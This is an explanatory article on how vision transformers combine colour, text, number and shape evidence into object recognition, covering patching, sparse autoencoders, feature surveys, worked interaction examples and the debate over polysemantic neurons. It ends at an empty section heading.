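# How vision transformers combine colour, printed text, numbers and shape to recognise whole objects

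## What a vision transformer computes and what counts as a circuit

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that splits an image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They took the transformer, a network built for strings of words, and fed it image patches instead. In a photograph of a school bus, a patch may hold a piece of yellow panel, half a letter or part of a tyre, but never the whole bus. The model outputs one name for the whole object, so it must combine evidence from the patches somewhere in its layers. To explain how it does this, researchers must find where the evidence is combined and check that the model's answer depends on those places.

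### From 196 patches to one class score

The usual example is ViT-B/16. The B stands for "Base", the smallest of the three model sizes in the original work, and the 16 is the side length of a patch in pixels. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch contains 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. A linear map learned in training converts these numbers into a vector called the patch token, which happens to have 768 entries too.

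The token does not yet record where its patch came from, so the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the grid. These embeddings carry no information about the two-dimensional layout at the start of training. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that by the end, nearby places have similar embeddings, as do places in the same row or column. The network also adds a CLS token (short for "class") at the front of the sequence, bringing the total to 197 tokens. The CLS token belongs to no patch, starts from the same learned vector for every image, and gathers information from the other tokens at successive layers.

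Twelve layers follow, each with an attention block of twelve heads running in parallel and then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, a small two-step network with 3,072 hidden units. After the last layer, a classifier uses only the CLS token to compute a score, called a logit, for each class. ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has a thousand classes. The model's answer is the class with the highest score. Because the classifier uses only the CLS token, information from a patch can affect the answer only if it reaches that token.

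Attention heads do the moving. From each token's current vector a head computes a query q, a key k and a value v, and the weight that token i gives to token j is

A_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √64)

where 64 is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights positive with a sum of one. The head then adds up the values of all tokens with these weights and writes the result to token i. In this way something about a tyre can travel from its own patch to the CLS token, or to a patch at the far end of the bus. Some heads in the lowest layers already spread their weight over most of the image, while others stay close to home, and the average distance grows with depth.

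An MLP block applies the same function to each token separately. It can compute new features from the information already at a token, including features that respond to several kinds of evidence at once, but it cannot bring in information from another patch.

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, trained a very small ViT on a hundred-class subset of ImageNet without attention blocks, so the network processed each patch separately and then pooled the results. This model classified 69.2% of validation images correctly, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary version. Predictions from the patches of a single image varied widely, often spreading across the equivalent of more than fifty classes. Pooled local predictions are evidently enough to classify most images in this task, so a correct label is rather weak evidence that a model has combined the parts of an object.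 However, separate patches may work less well in larger networks or with more classes.

### The residual stream

Each token keeps a running total. Leaving out a rescaling step before each block, a layer does this to a token's vector z:

z′ = z + (output of the attention heads)

z″ = z′ + (output of the MLP block, given z′)

Each block adds to the vector rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting sum the residual stream and describes it as a "communication channel", because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it. The paper is about language models, but the arithmetic is the same for images.

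The additive form makes circuit research feasible. The final CLS vector is the CLS token's starting value plus everything that 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks added to it, so we can ask what each of them contributed. A head in layer 2 can also affect an MLP block in layer 9 directly, because its output stays in the sum unless a later block cancels it. A vector with 768 entries can hold many signals at once, provided they lie along different directions.

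### Supervised ViTs, CLIP and DINO

The same architecture can learn from quite different material. A supervised ViT trains on photographs that people have labelled with a single class and nothing else, and training raises the score of the correct class.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes CLIP, an image encoder (in some versions a ViT) trained together with a text encoder on 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. For each batch of N pairs, training moves the image and text vectors of the N true pairs closer together and those of the N² − N mismatched pairs further apart. CLIP has no fixed list of classes. To classify a picture, one feeds the class names to the text encoder and scores each class by the similarity between its name's vector and the picture's vector. Radford and colleagues also found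 that CLIP had learned to read printed text.

DINO uses neither labels nor captions. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Two copies of a network, a "student" and a "teacher", receive different crops of the same image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. Only the student gets the small crops, so it has to produce from a small part of the image what the teacher produces from most of it. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) added a task in which some patches are hidden from the student, which has to match the teacher's output for those patches. The training set contained 142 million images. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) describes a later version that also uses no manual labels.

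The practical difference for circuits is that a DINO model has no class score until somebody trains a classifier on top of it. A circuit for "school bus" in such a model is therefore partly a circuit for the added classifier.

### Features, dictionaries and circuits

A feature is a direction or learned unit in the network's activations (the numbers inside it while it processes an image) that responds to one recognisable thing, such as a colour or a wheel. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and much recent work therefore looks for features with a second network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE takes the activation vector x at one layer, describes it by a long list z that is nearly all zeros, and rebuilds x from the list:

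z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)),  x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and training brings the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as it can. People then name the features by looking at the images and patches that activate each one most. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used SAEs for every layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and annotated about 6,600 features by hand. Its SAEs left up to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Circuit diagrams show this remainder as an "error" node, whose contents nobody has named.

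An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network and leaves open how an MLP block produced it. A transcoder is a sparse stand-in for the block itself. It takes the block's input and predicts the block's output, and Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, train it with the loss

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction, the first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises active features. The attraction is that the direct influence of an earlier feature on a later one splits into two factors: how active the earlier feature is on this input, and a fixed number that depends only on the weights. A cross-layer transcoder lets features from one layer contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers too. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace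 Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained them on two CLIP ViTs and recovered, averaged over layers, between 85 and 95% of the variance in the MLP outputs.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, repeats a warning from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah that a transcoder may predict the network's output correctly through a different internal mechanism from the one the network uses. So an arrow between two transcoder features is a hypothesis about the ViT until someone tests it by intervening on the ViT.

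A circuit is a small part of the computation, made of components and the connections between them, that accounts for a given behaviour. Papers differ in what they treat as a component. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) represent the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge connects two nodes if the output of one feeds into the other through the residual stream, and a circuit is a subset of the edges. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, the nodes are SAE features. The first kind of graph shows which components are connected, but not what information passes between them. The second has labelled nodes, but it averages each feature over all tokens, so it doesn't show where in the image the evidence was.

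### Ablation and patching

A feature can be active on pictures of buses without the model needing it to recognise a bus. Ablation tests whether the model needs the feature by replacing its activation with a neutral value, running the rest of the network as usual and measuring the change in the class score. The neutral value may be zero, or the feature's mean or median activation over a set of images.

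Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on another image. Żukowska and colleagues pair a clean photograph with a corrupted copy in which software has replaced the object with plausible background. If copying one head's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run brings the class score back up, that head carried information that the corruption had removed. The choice of images determines which information the test can detect. A bus and an empty road differ in every feature of the bus, whereas a yellow bus and the same bus in blue would differ only in colour.

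Weak results for single components are hard to interpret. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) patched every head in the vision encoders of several models that answer questions about images. For horizontal and vertical relations, no vision head in the Gemma, InternVL or Ministral models had a recovery score above 0.05. Patching heads one at a time cannot show whether the encoder's heads matter little for such questions or whether many of them share the work.

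It is also slow, since every component needs a run of its own. Attribution patching replaces all those runs with one estimate from the gradient, that is, from how fast the score m changes as the activation a changes:

estimated effect = (gradient of m with respect to a) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much changing a component would change the model's output. If the bus score rises by 3 for each unit of a "yellow" feature, and the feature falls from 2 in the clean run to 0.5 in the other, the estimated change in the score is 3 × (0.5 − 2) = −4.5. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component. The method assumes that the score changes linearly with each component. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) found in *Sparse Feature Circuits* that its estimates for a small language model were accurate for most components but too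 low in the earliest layers. Gradients in ViTs are also noisy, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that correcting them made circuits up to 1.6 times as faithful. Attribution patching is best used to shortlist components, which real interventions then have to confirm.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The standard score for a finished circuit comes from Marks and colleagues. Let m be the class score, G the full model, C the circuit, and "empty" the model with every component ablated. Then

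faithfulness = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

where m(C) is the score when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Completeness applies the same formula to the model without the circuit, with m(G without C) in place of m(C). A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which is confusing enough that some tables print 1 − completeness instead.

Suppose a photograph gets a "school bus" score of 12 from the full model and 2 from the empty one. With only the circuit working, the score is 10, so faithfulness is (10 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.8. With only the circuit ablated, the score is 3, so completeness is (3 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 0.1. Both results are good. If the score with the circuit ablated were 9 instead, faithfulness would still be 0.8, but completeness would be 0.7. The rest of the network could then produce most of the score without the circuit, so a diagram of the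 circuit would leave out a second route to the same answer.

The protocol is still used, for instance in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026). Its second half, the completeness test, is the weaker one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, cautions that performance is easy to reduce without removing the whole circuit, so low completeness may mean little. Results for the supervised ViT in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* support this. Averaged over circuit sizes, circuits of randomly chosen features scored 78.1% on 1 − completeness, compared with 99.6% for the best method. The gap was much wider on faithfulness, where the random circuits scored 30.2% and the best method 94.1%.

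Żukowska and colleagues use "faithful" in a different sense from the ratio above. They count a circuit as faithful if replacing all activations outside it with those from the corrupted image lowers task performance, in their case classification accuracy, by no more than a set tolerance. Their percentages are therefore not directly comparable with that ratio.

Both scores also depend only on the model's final output, so a circuit could score well even if the connections between its nodes are wrong. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* therefore adds a third measure, which is how far the activations of a circuit's later nodes fall when its nodes in one layer are ablated. In the supervised ViT, the average fall was 54.5% for the best circuits and 35.6% for random ones, a much smaller gap than on faithfulness.

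## How separate evidence can be joined: a constructed example

A photograph might show a racing car with red paint, a sponsor's name on the bonnet, a start number on the door and a low, wide body. These features appear in different patches, but all of them can raise the score for "racing car". A ViT can combine them through three operations. Attention copies information from one token to another, a unit in an MLP block responds when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and separate contributions add up in the class score.

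### Copying, thresholds and addition

An MLP block works on one token at a time, so attention must first bring together evidence from different patches. Elhage and colleagues point out that, for fixed attention weights, a head's output is a linear function of the source tokens. A head can therefore put "sponsor's name" and "start number" into the same vector, but they remain separate directions there, and nothing has yet responded to the pair. However, the attention weight depends on the product of a query from one token and a key from another, so a head may copy strongly only when the contents of two tokens match, which is already a joint response.

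A hidden unit in an MLP block takes a weighted sum of the entries in its token's vector, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The simplest is the ReLU, max(0, x), but standard ViTs use a smoother version called GELU. If the constant is negative enough, the unit's output stays near zero until several pieces of evidence are present, so the effect of red paint depends on what else the token contains.

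The classifier can add separate pieces of evidence without any unit that responds to both. Apart from a rescaling step, it takes a weighted sum of the entries in the final CLS vector, so if one head adds 1 to the racing-car score and another adds 2, the score rises by 3. This is often enough for a correct label, as Murphy's ViT without attention blocks showed.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a made-up language-model circuit that uses the first two operations in turn. The circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination of the two words.

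### The neighbour-gathering hypothesis

An informal online post proposes that ViTs do something similar with neighbouring patches. Some early heads would gather information from the patches around a given patch, and later heads would merge it in the central token. An MLP unit could then respond to the combination, such as the green diagonals and curves of a grasshopper's head. The post presents this as a hypothesis, before any experiments, and points to attention maps with narrow bands in the early layers and broad patterns in the late ones. The split into two steps is a little unclear, since a head that attends to a patch's neighbours already writes their contents into that patch's token.

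The first half has decent support. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) compared ViTs from six training methods, including full supervision, CLIP and DINO. They averaged each head's attention over 5,000 images, centring each map on the current patch. All six models had heads that attend to a spot just above, below or beside the current patch. A head that attends evenly in all directions can detect a nearby wheel, but not whether it is below or to the left. Walmer and colleagues argue that ViTs need these offset heads because, unlike convolutional networks, they have no built-in check for how two features are arranged. They infer this from the design, and removing the heads would test it more directly.

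The proposed order, local first and global later, matches the published findings less well. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that the lowest layers of a very large ViT attend both locally and globally, and the highest layers only globally. Walmer and colleagues found many global heads in the first layers, and attention distances dipped around layers 3 to 6.

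The closest evidence for the merging step comes from video. In *Beyond Head Importance*, Yang, Liu and Nie (2026) slightly disturbed the central token in V-JEPA, a video transformer, while keeping either the half of the heads with the shortest attention distances or the half with the longest. The long-range half produced larger responses at the edge of the frame in early layers, but the short-range half produced larger ones deeper in the network, so information can evidently travel far in short steps. Removing the most local 25% of heads also lowered action-recognition accuracy by 43.6 points, compared with 34.3 for removing the 25% that ranked highest in individual importance. Neither result shows a later head merging a wheel with a window, and Yang and colleagues say that their tests do not fully identify the pathways.

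### A racing-car unit with invented numbers

Researchers have measured circuits for wall clocks and school buses, but the arithmetic is easier to follow in an invented unit. Suppose attention has copied four pieces of evidence to the CLS token, where a unit computes

racing car = max(0, colour + text + number + shape − 2.5)

For one photograph, the values are 1 for colour, 1 for text, 0.5 for number and 2 for shape. They sum to 4.5, so the output is 2. Suppose this adds 2 to the class score.

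We can now remove each input in turn by setting it to zero. Without shape, the sum is exactly 2.5 and the output falls from 2 to 0. Removing only colour or only text lowers the output from 2 to 1, and removing only the number lowers it from 2 to 1.5. The four losses add up to 4.5, more than twice the intact unit's output.

Shape is necessary on this photograph because the output is zero without it, but it isn't sufficient, because shape alone gives max(0, 2 − 2.5) = 0. Heimersheim and Nanda link necessity and sufficiency to two directions of patching. "Noising" puts activations from a corrupted run into a clean run to test whether a component is necessary. "Denoising" puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising the shape reduces the racing-car unit's output to zero, and denoising only the shape leaves it at zero.

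These two findings may not hold for another photograph. If a very large sponsor's name raised the text input to 2, the three inputs other than shape would sum to 3.5, and the unit would output 1 even if the shape input were 0.

### Removing two inputs at once

If we remove colour and shape together, text and number sum to 1.5 and the output is 0. The loss is 2, whereas the single removals suggest 3. The interaction is the difference:

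interaction(A, B) = loss(A and B removed) − loss(A removed) − loss(B removed)

For colour and shape, the interaction is 2 − 1 − 2 = −1. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) define the interaction between two components of a language model in the same way. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports non-negligible interactions in a real model with 1.5 billion parameters.

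An interaction of zero is harder to interpret, because it can occur even when two features feed the same thresholded unit. Removing colour and text together causes a loss of 2, exactly the sum of their single losses, because the two removals bring the unit's summed input down to the threshold but not below it. With shape at 1.5 instead of 2, the same pair would have an interaction of −0.5. On the original photograph, the threshold's effect on colour, text and number appears only when all three are removed together. The loss is then 2, although the single losses add up to 2.5. A test of pairs on one image can therefore miss a real dependence.

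### A sum, an AND and an OR

Suppose the only inputs are colour and shape, and both are 1. A sum is colour + shape. An AND, which needs both inputs, is max(0, colour + shape − 1). An OR, which needs at least one, is min(1, colour + shape).

| Rule | Loss without colour | Loss without shape | Loss without both | Interaction | Gain from restoring colour alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
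| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 |

Removing one input at a time cannot distinguish the sum from the AND, and it makes both inputs of the OR look irrelevant. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) illustrates the AND and the OR with a dog. Patches showing the nose, tongue and cheek together form a snout, and masking any one of them removes the snout's contribution to the score. The dog's speckles contribute if either of two spotty regions is visible.

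Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, tested this pattern on connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR connection did little. The AND connections typically came from components with different functions, and the OR connections from components with the same function. This is a guess, but if ViTs are similar, colour and shape are more likely to be joined by AND connections, and two wheels of the same car by OR connections.

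ORs cause practical problems because networks contain backups. GPT-2 small has three heads that help to write the correct name at the end of a sentence about two people. Gong and colleagues report that removing all three reduces the correct name's lead of 2.57 over the wrong one by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the individual effects. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) presents the problem as somewhat less serious, because compensation is usually partial and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out. Borderline components may still be wrongly included or excluded.

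A loss of zero can also come from cancellation. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy network in which an input lowers the output through one path and raises it equally through another. The input's net effect is zero, although both paths are active.

### Why gradients at one image miss the interaction

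On the original photograph, the racing-car unit is above its threshold, where its output rises by 1 whenever any input rises by 1. Attribution patching therefore correctly estimates losses of 1 for colour, 1 for text, 0.5 for number and 2 for shape. It gives 3 for colour and shape together, because a linear estimate for a set is always the sum of the estimates for its members. This makes the estimated interaction zero for every pair, whatever the network computes.

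Second derivatives, which measure how one input changes the effect of another, don't fix the method here. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) notes that a ReLU network is made of flat pieces, so these derivatives are zero and methods based on them detect no interaction. GELU does curve near the threshold, but Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) warn in *H-Sets* that second derivatives can still understate interactions wherever the model has stopped responding to small changes. For the OR with both inputs at 1, even the first derivatives are zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient estimates for noising miss OR connections altogether.

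Integrated Gradients, the method on which Liu and colleagues build their path scores, instead averages the gradient along a straight line from an empty input to the photograph. The racing-car unit is above its threshold for the last four ninths of that line, so shape scores 0.89, colour and text 0.44 each, and number 0.22. The scores now add up to the output of 2. However, a plain sum that multiplied every input by 4/9 would get the same scores, so we cannot tell from them whether the unit has a threshold.

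### What an experiment must do to show integration

Features for red paint and for a low body may be active on the same photographs, or even at the same token, simply because many racing cars have both. To show that the model combines the two features, an experiment needs at least four conditions: both present, colour changed, shape changed, and both changed. Where matched images exist, it is better to replace activations with ones from those images than with zeros. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching from matched inputs because this controls what changes and tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces. The images here could be a red racing car, the same car in blue, a red van and a blue van, all with the same name and number.

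The choice of score also affects whether an interaction appears. Suppose colour and shape each add 2 to the logit lead of "racing car" over the only other class. The probability of "racing car" is then 98% with both, 88% with one and 50% with neither. Removing one lowers the probability by 10 points and removing both lowers it by 48, which looks like an OR even though the two contributions to the logit just add up. The interaction should therefore be measured on the logit or on the activation of a particular unit. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that the interaction between a component and the rest of the model is zero if everything downstream is affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. A clear interaction in the logit is thus evidence of a nonlinear step, although the rescaling before the classifier is also nonlinear and may produce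 a small interaction by itself.

A negative interaction doesn't prove that the model combines colour and shape as separate evidence, because it can also arise when one feeds into the other. If the model used colour boundaries to work out the shape, removing colour would also damage the shape feature. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found negative interactions in all 36 pairs they tested between one group of heads in GPT-2 small and the earlier heads that supply it with information. An experimenter therefore has to check that the shape feature stays intact when the colour changes. Path patching, which changes an activation for only one chosen receiver, can then find the unit that depends on both colour and shape.

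Varying the evidence by degrees also helps. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that a deletion is a single measurement and cannot distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds in proportion. With colour present, lowering the racing-car unit's shape input from 2 to 0 reduces its output in a straight line, just as in a plain sum. With colour removed, the line bends at 1, where the output reaches zero and stays at zero as shape falls further. With colour at half strength, the bend comes at 0.5. This shift rules out a plain sum, which has no bend, and a threshold on shape alone, which would bend at the same point whatever the colour.

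## Curve detectors and a cat-and-car neuron: the parts a circuit is made of

The racing-car unit took colour and shape as ready-made inputs. A trained ViT is not given these inputs, so researchers have to find the parts of the network that carry such evidence before they can draw a circuit. Most recent work on ViTs uses sparse autoencoder features as the parts. Researchers previously studied the network's individual neurons, and in late 2026 several argued that the field had abandoned this approach too early.

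### A survey of 6,600 features

The most systematic evidence on ViTs is the set of hand-labelled features in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*. Earlier studies had mostly looked at late layers and shown a few chosen examples, whereas this one sampled 200 features from each layer of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. Annotators saw the images that activated a feature most, along with the individual patches and the class labels. The patches matter because an early feature may be active on only one patch of an image, so the whole image gives little clue to what activated it.

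The team also checked whether features are easier to understand than single neurons. For each layer they drew 640 visualisations at random from both kinds, hid which was which, and rated each one as interpretable (1), maybe (0.5) or not (0), with a short explanation. People who work on interpretability may be too ready to see patterns, so 16 students with no special knowledge of the field did the same task for about two hours each. Both groups rated features significantly higher than neurons in every layer. A high rating shows that a person could see what the top examples have in common, but not that the description would predict the feature's activity on new images or that the model uses the feature.

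Ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. Many middle-layer features responded to things that take effort to recognise, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. This is a problem for circuit research because the middle layers lie between those that detect local patterns and those that detect whole objects, so much of the work of combining patterns into objects presumably happens there.

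The annotators sorted the features into eleven categories, including line, shape, colour, texture, object and position. Two further categories were "polysemantic", for features that respond to several unrelated things, and "uninterpretable", so an SAE does not guarantee that each feature has one clear meaning. Colour and line features were common in the early layers of the supervised ViT, and object features became more prominent in deeper layers. In layer 5, for example, one feature was active on the foreheads of many different animals. CLIP and DINOv2 showed a similar progression. The borders between categories depend partly on judgement, although the team cross-checked its labels.

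### The same progression with automatic labels

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, found much the same order without human raters. They used CLIP-Dissect, a method that gives each unit one word from a list of the 20,000 most common English words. It runs 113,305 images through the network and notes which ones activate the unit most. CLIP then scores how well each word fits each image, and the unit gets the word with the highest value of

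log E[p(word | top images)] − λ log p(word)

The second term penalises words that fit almost any image.

The study covered a supervised ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Colours were the main category in the first layer of all four models and had almost disappeared by the last. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, 19 different units were labelled "green". Early layers had fewer than a hundred distinct labels, and late layers had about twice as many, with more for objects, animals and plants. In CLIP's late layers, about a quarter of the labelled units were for activities such as golf or cooking, perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing.

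One-word labels probably exaggerate the role of colour in early layers, because "green" is a common word and a curve that opens to the lower left has no common name. Dorszewski and colleagues also kept only units that scored above their layer's mean, which left about 310 to 330 of 768 units in every layer. Their results therefore can't show whether units become more or less legible with depth, or confirm or contradict the dip in the middle layers.

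The same method was also applied to ResNet50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Each early unit therefore receives input from only a small region and can hardly respond to whole objects. A ViT can attend to the whole image from the first layer, and nothing in its design forces it to begin with colours and textures. Counts of distinct labels are hard to compare between the two designs because the ResNet50 layers in the study widen from 64 units to 2,048, and the number of reliably labelled units grows from 32 to 893, which leaves room for more labels in the later layers. The ViT layers all have 768 units, so the increase in their number of distinct labels is more informative.

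### Corners that cross a patch border

The ViT's first step is to cut the image into patches, and this affects its early features. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, feature 5 of layer 0 is active on L-shaped corners, but only when the corner is well aligned with the patch grid. If the corner straddles several patches, the feature stays inactive, because each patch then contains only a fragment of the corner, perhaps a single line, and no token starts out with the whole of it.

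A filter in a convolutional network moves across the image in small steps, so it can usually detect a corner anywhere in the image. In a ViT, shifting a photograph of a bus by half a patch may change which early features are active on a window frame, even though the frame looks the same to us. Later layers have to treat these different sets of features as evidence for the same window frame.

### From lines to curves

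Curve detectors were among the first features researchers studied closely in InceptionV1, a convolutional network from 2014. *Curve Detectors* describes them as a modest step beyond edge detectors, and researchers widely agree that edge detectors often form in a network's first layer. Artificial curves are also easy to generate, so an experimenter can vary the angle and measure the detector's response.

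The ViT survey repeated this test. The team made images in which each patch contained a curve, varied its angle and curvature, and plotted a feature's highest activation for each angle. This graph is called a radial tuning curve. Each curve detector in the second layer responded consistently to one angle, and together the detectors covered all angles. Because the graph shows the maximum over all patches and curvatures, it shows which angle activates a detector most strongly but not how well the detector responds to that angle in other patches or at other curvatures.

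Lines at several angles can produce a curve detector because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. Take an arch, the upper half of a circle. From left to right, the outline rises, runs level and falls. An invented unit could compute

arch = max(0, rising + level + falling − 2)

The output is 1 if all three lines are present with a value of 1, and 0 if one is missing. However, the unit would also respond to three separate strokes in the wrong order, unless the line features record where in the patch each line is. Even a feature as simple as an arch therefore depends on how its lines are arranged as well as on which lines are present.

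The team traced feature 801 in layer 3, which is active on upper-half curves, by using its activation in place of the class score in the attribution formula. In the resulting diagram, colour-contrast features in layer 0 feed a line detector in layer 1. Line detectors combine into a curve detector in layer 2, and curve and line detectors together produce feature 801. Researchers had described similar steps from contrast to line and from line to curve in InceptionV1, so two very different architectures seem to build curves in a similar way.

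The diagram averages over all tokens, so it doesn't show whether the lines came from one patch or from neighbouring ones. Its arrows are also gradient estimates, which could be tested by removing the line features and measuring the effect on feature 801.

### Where things are

A detector for arches doesn't say whether the arch is at the top or the bottom of the image. Some other features respond mainly to position, whatever the image shows. The team found them by calculating how much a feature's activity reveals about the place of a patch:

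I = (1/T) Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

Here T is the number of patches, f_p is how often the feature is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall. A feature that is active equally often at every position has f_p = f and scores zero. With natural logarithms, a feature that is always active across the top row of a 14 × 14 grid and never elsewhere scores about 0.26, well above the team's threshold of 0.05. If it were active there in only a tenth of images, it would score about 0.02. The method therefore finds position-specific features that are active in many images and may miss those that are active in few, although the team reports that other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

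Position detectors in early layers tend to cover a single row, column or patch. Later ones are more diffuse, probably because attention mixes information from different places. Together they cover the whole grid. The team also traced a feature in layer 3 that is active on the left side of objects. It draws on a broad position detector in layer 1, which combines sharper ones in layer 0.

This feature requires information about where the bus begins as well as position in the image, because the left side of a bus may be in the middle of the photograph. An unnamed error node in layer 2 also contributes to the feature and may carry some of that information.

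### Orientation at different depths

Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, measured how ViTs represent the angle of lines, using methods from research on the visual cortex. They showed the models striped patterns at 36 angles, five stripe widths and four offsets, or up to 720 images per model. For each unit, with a response r(θ) at each angle θ after subtracting its lowest response, they calculated

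OSI = |Σ r(θ) e^(2iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

The orientation selectivity index (OSI) is 0 for a unit that responds equally to all angles and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. The factor of 2 is there because a line turned by 180 degrees looks the same. A second measure, for the whole layer, compares how differently the layer represents two patterns with how far apart their angles are.

In most models this second measure rose in the early layers and fell later, which fits the line and curve detectors in the first few layers of the surveyed ViT. The orientation code lasted until about 60% of the way through the network in DINOv2 and DINOv3, but collapsed after about 10% in AIMv2, which learns by predicting an image piece by piece. In MAE it was still rising at the last layer. Model size mattered much less, since the measure followed almost the same curve in small and large versions of the same model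 in every family except AIMv2.

Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training method matters more than data or architecture. This is plausible, but they could vary training data and loss in a controlled way only within the CLIP-like models. The other model families differed in both training data and method.

They also found that a linear readout could recover the angle at all depths, even where the layer no longer arranged patterns by angle. So if a feature survey shows few line or colour features in late layers, that doesn't necessarily mean the model has discarded lines or colours. The information may still be available to a later MLP block or to the classifier.

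### Superposition and the cat-and-car neuron

Most of these findings rely on SAE features, which come from a second network whose output only approximates the first network's activations. Researchers accepted this limitation because single neurons seemed impossible to interpret. The best-known example of such a neuron is one in InceptionV1 that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing a direction across several neurons.

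Consider an invented layer with two neurons that has to represent cats, cars and trees. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read out "cat", a later unit multiplies the activations by the cat direction and adds up the results. For a photograph of a cat, the reading is 1 for cat and −0.5 for car and tree, and a threshold at zero removes the negative readings. If a cat and a car appear together, both readings drop to 0.5, so the scheme works as long as the three things rarely occur together. Neither neuron has a simple meaning on its own. The first is positive for cats and negative for cars and trees, and other directions would have grouped them differently. If real networks work like this, we have to recover the directions before we can understand the parts, which is what SAEs are designed to do.

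In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the main examples. Cammarata, who works at the AI start-up Goodfire, had helped to publish one of them in 2020. In the new account, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, which a cat's face and the front of a car share. A Chinese news article, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), reports that the neuron also responds to foxes' pointed faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat, and that round things push its activation in the negative direction. Cammarata's team reportedly found this by looking at both ends of the neuron's range and using synthetic test images whose activations were closer to those of real photographs. Older synthetic images tended to include fur and whiskers because ImageNet contains so many animals.

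A vision model could plausibly represent V shapes, since the hand-labelled features from the ViT survey include them too. The explanation can be tested the same way as a curve detector, by drawing plain Vs at different angles and sizes and checking whether the neuron responds to them more than to round-faced cats.

In the 2020 example, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Researchers thought this stored the car signal for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, as far as Cammarata knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind. In 高's account, gradient tracing and ablation showed that the "dog" neurons detect something symmetrical facing the camera, and that their signal goes on to both car and dog circuits. With that label, the arrow from car to dog in a circuit diagram is a sensible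 step in recognising a car from the front, rather than the accident of storage it seemed to be under the old label.

### Retrained versions of InceptionV1

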